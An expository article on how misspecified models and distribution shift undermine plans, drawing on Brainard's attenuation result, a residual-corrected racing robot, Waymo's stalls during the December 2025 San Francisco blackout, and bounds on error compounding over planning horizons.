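# When unmodelled factors overwhelm a plan: model misspecification and distribution shift

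## Plans, models and what models leave out

Planning means choosing actions by predicting what they will lead to. Control engineers, economists and artificial intelligence researchers treat it in much the same way. Someone writes down, or a machine learns, a *model*, which is a description of how the world responds to actions. A search procedure tries out sequences of actions on the model, and the person or machine in charge carries out the sequence with the best predicted outcome. A model is always far simpler than what it describes, but this usually does no harm. For example, people can find their way across town with a street map that leaves out the paving stones.

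A plan can fail because of something its model left out. Two terms cover most of these failures. *Misspecification* means that no setting of a model's parameters describes the true process, so more data alone cannot make the model correct. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which people build a model or a rule of behaviour and those in which they use it. The two often occur together, and a shift tends to expose misspecification.

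### The planning problem

A small wheeled robot has to carry a parcel across a city. The *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as the robot's position, speed, battery charge and perhaps the colour of the next traffic light. An *action* is anything the robot can choose to do at that moment, such as a motor command or a turn. The model represents how the state changes after each action, and a model learned from data is usually called a *world model*. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, such as going north along the canal, crossing the second bridge and turning left at the church, chosen because the model predicts that it will lead to a good outcome. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation, including one in which the second bridge is closed. A *learned policy* is a policy produced by training on data or experience.

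The *reward* is a number that scores how good each step is, say minus one for every second on the road and plus a thousand for delivering the parcel to the right door, and the planner looks for the plan with the highest total. The *horizon* is the number of steps the plan looks ahead. Many formulations have no fixed cut-off and instead multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. The effective horizon is then $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 for $\gamma = 0.999$.

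A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R(s, a)$ and the discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action. *Beyond the Markov Property* (Abel and Herrmann, 2025), a set of lecture slides from Edinburgh, distinguishes reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns to maximise reward by interacting with the process, from planning, in which the agent computes the best policy from complete knowledge of the process.

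Nobody has complete knowledge of a city, so the planner computes the best policy for its model rather than for the city itself. In a common refinement, the agent observes only some of the state variables and keeps a probability distribution over the rest. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) takes this approach. Although the approach can't account for a variable that the model lacks, it helps when the model has a variable for whether the bridge is open and the robot cannot see the bridge.

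### Prediction and residual

Write $s_t$ for the state at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $f$ for the model's prediction. Then

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + e_t, \qquad e_t = e(s_t, a_t, w_t).$$

The term $e_t$ is the *residual*, the difference between what happened and what the model predicted. $w_t$ stands for everything that affects the next state but is left out of the model, such as wet leaves, a loose wheel or a street festival. The first equation holds for any model, however bad, because $e_t$ is defined to make it hold, so the important question is what $e_t$ depends on.

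Suppose the model predicts that ten seconds at some motor command will move the robot 15 metres, but the robot moves only 13. The residual is minus 2 metres. If this shortfall occurs only on gravel, and the model has no variable for the surface, the residual depends on $w_t$. If it occurs only at full throttle, the residual depends on the action, and a more ambitious plan can increase its magnitude.

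Planners commonly proceed as if the residual were zero or averaged out to zero. They are then making an *action-based prediction*, which forecasts the outcome from the planned actions and assumes that everything outside the model is absent or unchanged. For example, "The robot reaches the church in nine minutes" is short for "The robot reaches the church in nine minutes if nothing outside the model interferes."

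Engineers often write their systems this way. *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Residual Dynamics for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) starts from known "nominal" dynamics and adds an unknown residual for what is hard to model in advance, such as tyre contact with the terrain or aerodynamic forces. A matrix specifies which components of the state the residual enters, so gravel might affect the speed but not the battery reading. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) defines the residual slightly differently, as the *expected* next state minus the prediction, which excludes random variation. This residual has a baseline size on the data used to fit the model and grows with distance from those data.

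The dependence on $w_t$ shows up when the same action from similar states leads to clearly different outcomes. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) describes this for ground robots, where the outcomes differ because of wind, terrain friction or motor wear that the model leaves out. A model fitted to all those trips together can only predict a compromise between their outcomes.

### Chance, thin data and the wrong form

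A residual can come from chance, from parameters that someone estimated on too little data, or from misspecification. The remedies have little in common.

More data can't remove *aleatoric* uncertainty. If a dog runs in front of the robot, nothing in the robot's information could have predicted it, and a million more trips would only improve the estimate of how often dogs appear. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more data can reduce it. A designer who has timed the robot on three trips has a poor estimate of its speed, and three hundred trips will give a better one.

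As an example of misspecification, suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second on the flat and 1.0 uphill. Its sensors record the slope, but the designer's formula uses one speed for all streets. In the robot's home district, nine tenths of the trips are on the flat. Least squares, the standard fitting method, gives the speed with the smallest average squared error, which approaches 1.45 metres per second as the data accumulate. This speed is wrong for every street, and more data won't correct it because the formula ignores slope.

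Statisticians who fit computer simulations to measurements know this effect well. A widely used framework by Kennedy and O'Hagan, which *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) reviews, splits each observation into the simulation's output at its best parameter values, a *discrepancy* function for the systematic error that remains at those values, and measurement noise. Without the discrepancy term, the fitting procedure adjusts the parameters to compensate for the wrong structure, and they often come out biased. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding the term when the residuals after fitting follow a smooth or correlated pattern as conditions vary. The robot's residuals follow such a pattern, averaging plus 0.05 on flat streets and minus 0.45 on hills, a difference that chance alone would not produce.

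So more data reduce the error from badly estimated parameters but not the error from chance or misspecification. Even that reduction depends on where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a deliberately tiny example, adapted here to the robot. Suppose all logged trips are on the west bank of the river, and nothing in them indicates whether the ferry on the east bank accepts robots. The robot then cannot answer that question from a west-bank log of any length, but one visit to the ferry settles it. If a small share $\eta$ of the trips does cross the river, the robot needs on the order of $1/\eta$ trips before it learns much about the ferry from the log. The robot's problem is ignorance rather than misspecification, since its model may well have a variable for the ferry, but more west-bank data will not solve it.

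The line between chance and misspecification depends partly on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model can find structure in what a simpler one treats as irreducible noise. For example, dogs will appear less random to a robot whose model has a variable for "park nearby". But according to *JUCAL* (2026), measuring more features for each observation can also raise epistemic uncertainty, even as it lowers the apparent randomness, because there is more to estimate from the same number of trips. Researchers also disagree about whether the error from a wrong model is aleatoric or epistemic. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes two schools. One counts the error of the best model in the chosen family as aleatoric, because infinite data would not remove it, and the other counts it as epistemic, because a better family would.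 Both schools have the facts right, which is a good reason to treat misspecification as a separate source of uncertainty.

### New situations and new dynamics

Now the operator moves the robot to a district where every street goes uphill. The same command on the same slope still gives the same speed, and only the mix of streets has changed. The formula is now off by 0.45 metres per second on every street. In the home district, it was off by that much on one street in ten and by 0.05 on the others. The average squared error therefore rises ninefold, from 0.0225 to 0.2025. The formula was always this inaccurate on hills, but the home district had few of them.

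In a *covariate shift*, the inputs follow a new distribution while the relation between inputs and outcome stays fixed. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that if the model is correctly specified, ordinary fitting still leads to the best predictions given enough data. But an over-constrained model may fit well only in some regions of the input space, in which case a shift to other regions matters.

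*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows how much misspecification can matter when conditions change. Suppose the family of models contains one that is never off by more than $\varepsilon$ in any situation, and no situation becomes more than $C$ times as common in the new conditions as it was in training. Even with unlimited data, least squares can then have a squared error of nearly $C\varepsilon^2$ in the new conditions, although the good model's squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2$. The proof constructs a bad model whose errors all fall in a region that is rare in training and common afterwards, so it fits the training data slightly better than the good model.

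The robot is a mild example of this. A single speed of 1.25 is off by 0.25 everywhere, hill or no hill, and would have been safer for the move. But least squares doesn't select it, because its squared error at home is 0.0625, compared with 0.0225 for the speed that was fitted there. Amortila and colleagues also give a fitting procedure that avoids the factor $C$, so the error of a wrong model need not be amplified in this way, provided the family contains a model that is close to the truth everywhere.

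A different kind of change affects how actions produce outcomes. If the city relays its hills with rough cobbles, or the robot's bearings wear out, the same command on the same slope produces a lower speed. A model that was exactly right last month is now wrong, and the old data come from a process that no longer exists. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a delivery rover whose policy and world model come from a city with temperate weather. Elsewhere, friction, visibility and mechanical stress may all differ, and a conventional planner cannot identify which mechanism has changed.

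Observations sometimes fit more than one explanation of what changed. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a fair coin that, after tampering, lands heads three times in four. The tampering might turn half the tails into heads, or it might turn all the tails into heads and half the original heads into tails, and the frequencies would be the same.

The kind of shift also depends on which variables the model includes. A wet autumn is a change in the dynamics if the model has no variable for the road surface, but if it has one, the autumn only makes a familiar situation more frequent. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) argues that modern models have so many parameters, and can express so much, that they are "approximately" well-specified. This is plausible for the shape of the relation, since a large network could easily fit the robot's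 two speeds. But the network's size does not help with a variable that is missing from its inputs. The influence of such a variable looks like noise while its distribution stays the same, and like new dynamics once that distribution changes.

### Why some omission is unavoidable

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain why an agent inside its world cannot include everything in its model. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, and can hold the entire game, and every other game he might be playing, in his head. Emmy is part of the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world, so an accurate and detailed model of it will not fit inside her, and a complete one would have to include a full-sized model of Emmy.

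Textbook Bayesian reasoning starts with a set of possible worlds that includes the true one, and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. The assumption that the true world is in the set is called *realizability*. Emmy cannot store even one fully correct hypothesis, so ruling out false ones may not lead her to the truth, and she can settle on a model that is wrong as well as incomplete.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of the size argument in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Their environment is an unbounded collection of cells that all follow the same local rule and can together run any program, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white squares. The agent is a finite part of that environment. Its capacity cannot exceed the size of its internal state, so however large its designers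 make it, there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it cannot realise. Predicting a square's colour further ahead in the Game of Life also requires knowing more of the grid. Its next colour depends on its current colour and those of the 8 squares around it. Two steps ahead, its colour depends on 24 surrounding squares, and ten steps ahead, on 440.

The *big world hypothesis* of Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton is a similar claim, but an empirical one. According to a summary of a talk by Javed from the Canadian institute Amii (2023), the world in many problems is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy or the *value function* (the total future reward to expect from each state). The hypothesis is narrower than the theorem, which covers every embedded agent, but it concerns the task itself. The theorem does not show that the sequences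 beyond an agent's reach are relevant to delivering parcels.

An incomplete model can still be adequate. A robot on a fenced, flat warehouse floor could do very well with a model that leaves out the weather. *Embedded Agency* also concedes that a small agent might in some sense have the right model, consisting of the true laws of physics and the initial conditions, and lack only the computing power to work out what follows. This makes little difference to a planner, because a consequence it cannot compute in time ends up in the residual along with the facts it never had.

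Size is not the only obstacle to an accurate model. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a map of a road still under construction, whose builders will read the map and then deliberately build something different. No amount of memory would make that map accurate. The robot faces at least a little of the same problem in a city, because the people there react to it.

### When the categories stop fitting

The residual can be calculated only if both of its terms use the same variables, and sometimes the variables themselves stop being usable. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when an agent or its designers move to a new model in which the old concepts no longer apply, or apply in several conflicting ways. He describes a model by its features, the range of environments in which it works and the probabilities that connect the features. A finer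 model can divide what the coarser one treated as a single case. For example, "a litre of gas at standard conditions" is one situation under the ideal gas law but several under van der Waals's equation, where nitrogen and oxygen behave differently.

That division does little damage by itself, but it can when a goal depends on the old category. The robot earns its reward for leaving the parcel "at the door". In the home district, every building has one door and the recipient lives behind it. The new district has towers with a lobby, a goods entrance and a wall of lockers. On every earlier trip, all the natural readings of "at the door" meant the same place. Now they mean different places, and measuring speed and slope more accurately will not show which one is intended.

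Splintering and distribution shift can occur separately. A hill steeper than any the robot has met before is a distribution shift, but "hill" still means the same thing. Engineers who fit a new sensor may find that one of their categories was really two, even though the robot has not left its usual streets. In the district of towers, the model's predictions of position, speed and arrival time can all be accurate even when the robot leaves the parcel at the goods entrance while the recipient waits in the lobby.

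## How the unmodelled part of an outcome grows

The residual has overwhelmed a plan when acting on the model leads to a worse expected result than doing nothing. This can happen even if the model is right on average, because it depends on how the residual varies with the action. A plan with very unpredictable results can still be the best one available.

### Noise that leaves the best action unchanged

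Suppose a finance ministry wants national spending to rise by a target $T$ of 10 billion. Its only action, $a$, is a tax cut, also in billions. According to its model, each billion of tax cuts raises spending by $b$ billion. Everything else that affects spending, such as the harvest or foreign demand, goes into a term $z$:

$$\text{outcome} = b\,a + z.$$

Here $z$ averages zero, has variance $\tau^2$ and does not depend on the tax cut. The ministry judges a plan by its squared miss, which is the square of the difference between the outcome and the target. The expected squared miss is

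$$E[(ba + z - T)^2] = (ba - T)^2 + \tau^2.$$

The ministry can influence only the first part, which is zero at $a = T/b$. With $b = 1$, the best tax cut is 10 billion whether $\tau$ is 0 or 100. At $\tau = 100$, spending typically ends up about 100 billion from the target, and it falls in nearly half of all cases. But the tax cut still lowers the expected squared miss from 10,100 to 10,000, the same reduction of 100 it would achieve without noise.

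Economists use the term *certainty equivalence* for the principle that a policy-maker can act as if there were no uncertainty about outside disturbances. *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, a Bank of England paper, traces the principle to work by Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1958. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000) sets out the fairly strict conditions under which it holds. The economy has to be linear, and the policy-maker has to know its structure and aim to minimise squared misses from its target.

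A large $z$ makes it harder to find out whether the plan works. At $\tau = 100$, the ministry would need about 400 comparable tax cuts before the average effect of 10 billion was two standard errors from zero. No ministry will ever have that many, so the ministry could follow the best plan for decades without clear evidence that it helps.

### Uncertainty about what the action does

Now suppose the uncertainty is about the tax cut itself. Households may spend the money, save it, or take the cut as a sign of trouble and save even more than before. Leaving out $z$ for the moment,

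$$\text{outcome} = (b + e)\,a,$$

where $e$ averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$. The model still predicts $ba$, which is correct on average, but the residual is now $e \cdot a$ and grows with the tax cut. The expected squared miss is

$$E[((b+e)a - T)^2] = (ba - T)^2 + \sigma^2 a^2,$$

because the cross term contains the average of $e$, which is zero.

If the ministry acts on its model and chooses $a = T/b$, the first part disappears and $\sigma^2 T^2 / b^2$ remains. If it does nothing, the squared miss is $T^2$. Acting on the model is therefore worse than doing nothing when the standard deviation of the effect is larger than its average ($\sigma^2 > b^2$).

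The ministry can do better than either. Setting the derivative of the expected squared miss to zero gives the best action,

$$a^* = \frac{bT}{b^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

This result comes from Brainard (1967), *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*. With $b = 1$ and a target of 10, doing nothing always gives a squared miss of 100. The other figures are below.

| $\sigma^2$ | Action if the ministry trusts the model | Expected squared miss | Best action | Expected squared miss |
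|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 5 | 50 |
| 9 | 10 | 900 | 1 | 90 |

A simple case with two equally likely effects reproduces these numbers. At $\sigma^2 = 1$, each billion of tax cuts raises spending by either 0 or 2 billion. A cut of 10 billion then raises spending by 0 or 20 billion, which misses the 10 billion target by as much as doing nothing would. A cut of 5 billion raises it by 0 or 10 billion, so it hits the target half the time. At $\sigma^2 = 9$, each billion either raises spending by 4 billion or lowers it by 2 billion. A cut of 10 billion then either raises spending by 40 billion or lowers it by 20 billion, missing the target by 30 billion either way. A cut of 1 billion is still slightly better than no cut.

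So even a very unreliable action is worth taking on a small scale if its average effect is in the right direction. Any tax cut smaller than twice $a^*$ is better than none. At $\sigma^2 = 9$ that limit is 2 billion, while the ministry that trusts its model cuts taxes by 10 billion.

According to *Uncertainty and Simple Monetary Policy Rules*, another Bank of England paper, Charles Holt showed in 1962 that policy performs worse when the model's parameters are uncertain, and Brainard then worked out the best response. Central bankers call this response the principle of attenuation. Reinhart (2003) writes in *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World* that a bank unsure how strongly its instrument affects spending should move that instrument less than it would if it were sure. Brock, Durlauf and West (2003) extended the framework to a broader class of uncertainty about models.

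### What the formula needs, and where it fails

Brainard's formula requires a known $\sigma^2$. A planner who left out the factor behind $e$ has in effect set $\sigma^2$ to zero, and will choose $T/b$. Experience may not correct this mistake if the planner has only tried small changes. Suppose $\sigma = 3$ and the ordinary noise $z$ has a standard deviation of 10. If the ministry has only tried tax cuts of 1 billion, its residuals have had a standard deviation of 10.4, which nobody could tell apart from 10 without a great many observations. With a cut of 10 billion, the standard deviation would be 31.6.

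A systematic error leads to a similar threshold. If each billion actually raises spending by $b + m$, with $m$ fixed, a ministry that trusts its model misses by $|m|T/b$. This is worse than doing nothing only if $|m|$ exceeds $b$, meaning the true effect is more than twice the prediction or in the opposite direction. So a model whose predicted effect is wrong by half is still well worth following. If the effect is both biased and variable, the condition becomes $m^2 + \sigma^2 > b^2$.

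Reinhart notes that a large body of work since 1967 has found that attenuation is not always the right response to an uncertain effect. The same algebra gives one exception. Suppose tax cuts work best in a slump, so that $e$ tends to be high when $z$ is low. If the covariance of the two is $c$, the best action is $(bT - c)/(b^2 + \sigma^2)$. With $b = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\tau = 20$ and a correlation of −0.75, $c$ is −15, and the best tax cut is 12.5 billion. A ministry with no doubts would choose only 10 billion. The larger cut is better here because it also works as insurance against bad years.

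The comparison also assumes that the only harm from doing nothing is missing the target. That is reasonable for a tax cut, but a car that stops in the middle of an intersection blocks other traffic.

### A robot that goes too fast for its model

In the ministry's case, a more ambitious target makes the misses larger but does not change which option is better. If $T$ doubles, the expected squared miss quadruples whether the ministry acts on the model or does nothing. Ambition alone can turn a good plan into a bad one only if the residual grows faster than the action.

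Suppose $b = 1$ and the standard deviation of the residual is $0.1a^2$. Acting on the model then has an expected squared miss of $0.01T^4$. With a target of 5, this is 6.25, compared with 25 for doing nothing. With a target of 20, it is 1,600, compared with 400 for doing nothing. The two are equal at a target of 10, so acting on the model is better than doing nothing only when the target is below 10.

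*RACER* (Liu, Eisman and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to this in a racing robot with four legs and a wheel on each leg. A planner tests sequences of commands on a model ten times a second. Each command sets a forward speed and a turning rate. A learned policy, the tracker, converts the chosen command into leg and wheel movements. The planner's basic model is a *unicycle*, a point that moves in the direction it faces and turns at the commanded rate. It leaves out tyre slip, hardware delays and motor limits.

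Their system, RACER, adds a correction to the unicycle:

$$\text{predicted next state} = u(s_t, a_t) + g(s_t, a_t).$$

The state $s_t$ consists of the robot's position, heading, forward speed and turning rate, and $a_t$ is the command. The unicycle model's prediction is $u$, and $g$ is a neural network that predicts the residual from $s_t$ and $a_t$.

Liu and colleagues trained the network to predict the difference between the next state in each recorded transition and the unicycle model's prediction. They began with 10 million simulated transitions, which covered the range of speeds and turns that the planner would consider, then refined the network on about 400 transitions from the real robot. Refining on so few transitions could easily have erased what the network had learned in simulation, so they froze the original weights and trained only a *low-rank* correction, which restricts each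 layer to a few directions of change.

They then raced the real robot with and without the residual term at three speed caps, making three runs of three laps at each cap.

| Speed cap (m/s) | Residual term | Clean laps per run, out of 3 | Average speed (m/s) | Largest deviation from the planned line (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | with | 3.0 | 1.21 | 0.42 |
| 1.5 | without | 2.3 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
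| 2.0 | with | 3.0 | 1.41 | 0.45 |
| 2.0 | without | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 3.2 | with | 3.0 | 1.95 | 0.35 |
| 3.2 | without | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

The robot and the unicycle model were the same in every row, and the caps differed only in how fast the operators let the robot go. The tracker's training had rewarded it for behaving like a unicycle, and at low speeds it did. Its error increased with forward speed and with changes in turning rate. In simulation, the unicycle model's predictions became very inaccurate in fast corners, even one step ahead. Errors can also accumulate over many steps, but this model was already inaccurate before they did. On the real track, at a cap of 3.2 metres per second, the robot without the residual term failed at the first corner.

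The number of runs is small. At the lowest cap, seven clean laps against nine is weak evidence of a difference, especially since the reported spread implies that both missing laps came from a single run. At the two higher caps, all 18 laps were clean with the residual term and none were clean without it, which is hard to attribute to luck. But all these results come from one type of robot on a test track.

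At the lowest speed cap, 1.5 metres per second, the robot was also faster without the residual term, averaging 1.49 metres per second against 1.21 with it. The 1.49 can't include zeros for the two laps that were not clean, because the clean laps would then have had to exceed the cap. Counting those two laps as zeros would reduce the average to about 1.16. But on the clean laps, the simple model was good enough, and the correction seems to have slowed the robot somewhat.

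The correction is itself a model and can also be wrong. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues changed the gain of the robot's joints, which determines how strongly the motors correct errors in position. The simulated data used a gain of 70. When the real gain differed from that by 50, the network with the low-rank restriction averaged 2.33 clean laps out of 3. A network refined on the same real data without the restriction completed no clean laps. One trained on the real data alone averaged 1.00, but its results varied widely.

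The network's only inputs are the state and the command, so it can learn that fast corners are a problem but not that the floor is wet today. The researchers leave open how to adapt the correction safely during a run or in an uncontrolled environment.

### The San Francisco blackout

An omitted factor can also become important while the plan stays the same. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. Traffic lights went dark across the area. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had hundreds of cars there, and many stopped at intersections or in traffic lanes.

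Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published in the following days, explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car may occasionally request confirmation from a remote human agent that it is safe to proceed. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they worked well in smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed.

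Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. The first signals went dark around noon, and for some hours its cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above the usual level, and answers took longer. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some of them at intersections. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

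For a single car, asking for help is a sensible plan as long as the answer comes quickly. The wait depends on how many other cars are asking, but in normal conditions this hardly matters. Waymo reports 829 cars for the affected area. If each had a 1% chance of needing help in any given minute, and their problems were unrelated, about eight would ask in a typical minute, and more than 20 would ask in only about one minute in several thousand. A blackout gives all the cars the same problem, so many more may ask at once.

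The delay can then grow very quickly. If the agents can answer 30 requests a minute, waits are short when 25 arrive each minute, but when 40 arrive, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next will wait more than three minutes. These figures are invented because Waymo has not published its own, but any queue grows like this when requests arrive faster than people can answer them.

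Brainard's advice to do less under uncertainty would not have helped, because waiting for confirmation was already the cautious choice. It was probably the safest choice for one car on an ordinary day, but many cars waiting at dark intersections added to the congestion.

### What the city found

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes between noon and 11 p.m., using the regulator's definition of a car that cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of them the car drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the other cars. Waymo cautions that the count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers, and that the cars may not always have needed help. Only 829 cars were in the area, so some must have stopped more than once. Some later accounts, including the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's, mistook the number of stops for the number of cars and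 reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Waymo was no longer taking new passengers, but its cars still had to get off the streets.

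Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to an active fire, and a third was in the way at the burning substation. City records also show that first responders moved stopped cars in at least four incidents, while Waymo knew of two.

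SFMTA cautions that these records probably undercount incidents because city staff were busy with the emergency, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. The agency also had no access to Waymo's detailed data on where each stop happened and how long it lasted. The backlog is a plausible explanation and fits the timing of the reports, but the evidence for it comes mainly from Waymo.

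Outside experts at first suspected a different cause, a loss of mobile phone service that cut the cars off from the remote agents, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo does not mention such a loss in its account. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, considered several explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He also pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to solve if the company treats each car as independent.

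The critics agreed that Waymo should have been prepared. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, disputed that this was an edge case, telling Axios that California loses power all the time. In any system, a well-known factor can be missing from the model because its influence was small when the designers built the system. Waymo comes close to conceding this when it says that its confirmation checks date from early deployment and that it is now adapting them to its current scale.

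### After the blackout

Waymo told the regulator that an internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It said it can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more information so that they ask for confirmation less often. In the terms used for the delivery robot, the model now has a variable for blackouts.

At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or about one for every 43. Its representatives would not say how many extra staff it had hired to handle surges. They also declined to tell the supervisors how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

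The California Public Utilities Commission has so far dealt with the blackout only indirectly. In *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (14 August 2026), its staff approved an expansion of Waymo's service after asking for more information about the company's procedures during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but the staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review. A different agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles, is responsible for deciding whether the cars can operate safely on public roads.

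By then stalled robotaxis had already been involved in another San Francisco traffic jam, this time without a blackout. More than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for the fireworks on 4 July, and driverless cars stalled in traffic lanes despite advance planning and a digital boundary to manage them. In CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*, officials and transport advocates describe shuttle buses stuck in the same jam, cars that reportedly ran out of battery, and tow trucks that needed three to four hours for some removals. Nobody has shown that a backlog of requests caused this jam, but a variable for blackouts could not have helped, because the traffic lights were not the problem.

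## How errors accumulate over the length of a plan

A planner that looks fifty steps ahead applies its model fifty times, and each prediction after the first starts from the previous one. An error in the first step therefore affects the input to every later step. Its effect on the final prediction depends largely on whether the system shrinks or enlarges small differences.

### The same error in three systems

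Let $e_t$ be the gap between the predicted and the actual state after $t$ steps. Each step multiplies the existing gap by a factor $a$ and adds a new error of 0.01:

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + 0.01.$$

If the gap starts at zero, it is $0.01\,(a^n-1)/(a-1)$ after $n$ steps, or simply $0.01\,n$ when $a = 1$.

| Factor $a$ | Gap after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
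| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

A heated room has a factor below 1, because a model that predicts too high a temperature also predicts too much heat loss, which shrinks the error. Working out a ship's position from its speed and heading typically has a factor of 1, because a mistake made in the first hour is still there in the tenth. A broom balanced on a hand has a factor above 1, because the further it tilts, the faster it falls.

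After ten steps the three gaps are still similar, so a designer who tests a model only on short sequences could miss the difference. A better model also helps much less in the third system. If the plan tolerates a gap of 1, cutting the error per step from 0.01 to 0.001 extends the usable plan from 100 steps to 1,000 when $a = 1$, but only from about 25 to about 48 when $a = 1.1$.

The recursion assumes that all the errors point the same way. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go in either direction, many would cancel, and the typical gaps after 50 steps would be 0.02, 0.07 and 2.6. But omitted factors often push in one direction for a long time, as a headwind does.

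For a learned model, the *Lipschitz constant* $K$ takes the place of $a$. A function is $K$-Lipschitz if two inputs never lead to outputs more than $K$ times as far apart. Suppose the model's one-step error never exceeds $\delta$. The gap after the next step then has two parts. One is the error the model would make from the true state, which is at most $\delta$. The other is the difference between its predictions from the true state and from the predicted one, which is at most $K e_t$. Together they give

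$$e_{t+1} \le K e_t + \delta.$$

This is a worst case, because a model with $K = 1.1$ may enlarge differences in only a few situations that the plan never reaches. Designers can force $K$ below 1 during training, but this doesn't help with a broom. Two predicted brooms will then never drift apart, but the real one will still fall over, so the error moves into $\delta$. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that a low one-step error is not enough, and that errors have to stay bounded over the horizon that planning requires.

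### From wrong states to lost reward

The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, converts a model's one-step error into an error in predicted reward. It compares the same policy in the real process and in the model. Here the model's rewards are correct and each lies between 0 and 1, so the total over an effective horizon of $h$ steps is at most $h$. The one-step error $\delta$ is now the *total variation distance*, the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, so an error of 0.01 means that 1% is misplaced. The limit on this error has to hold in every state.

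The original lemma puts the gap in total reward at no more than $h(h-1)\delta$. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, improve this to

$$\frac{h(h-1)\,\delta}{1+(h-1)\,\delta}.$$

For $\delta = 0.01$ the two bounds are as follows.

| Effective horizon (also the largest possible reward) | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
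| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At a horizon of 1,000, the original bound is ten times the largest possible reward, so it is useless. Its proof allows the model to misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, so the total exceeds 100% beyond 100 steps. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the model and the real process still share. At least 99% of it remains shared after each step, which leaves at least 90% after ten steps and at least about 37% after a hundred. Only the probability they no longer share can contribute to the gap between the predicted and real reward.

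They also show by example that no smaller bound is possible. In a delivery version of their example, a robot earns 1 for every step it stays on a canal path. Its model predicts that it will never leave the path, but in reality it has a 1% chance at each step of sliding into the canal, after which it earns nothing more. With an effective horizon of 100, the model predicts a total of 100 and the true expectation is 50.3, so a 1% error at each step leads the model to predict about twice the plan's true value.

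If the planner chooses whichever policy looks best in the model, the guarantee is weaker still, because the model may overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one. The loss compared with the truly best policy is then at most twice the bound. This doubled bound is 1.65 out of 10 at the shorter horizon and 99.5 out of 100 at the longer one, where it rules out almost no possible loss.

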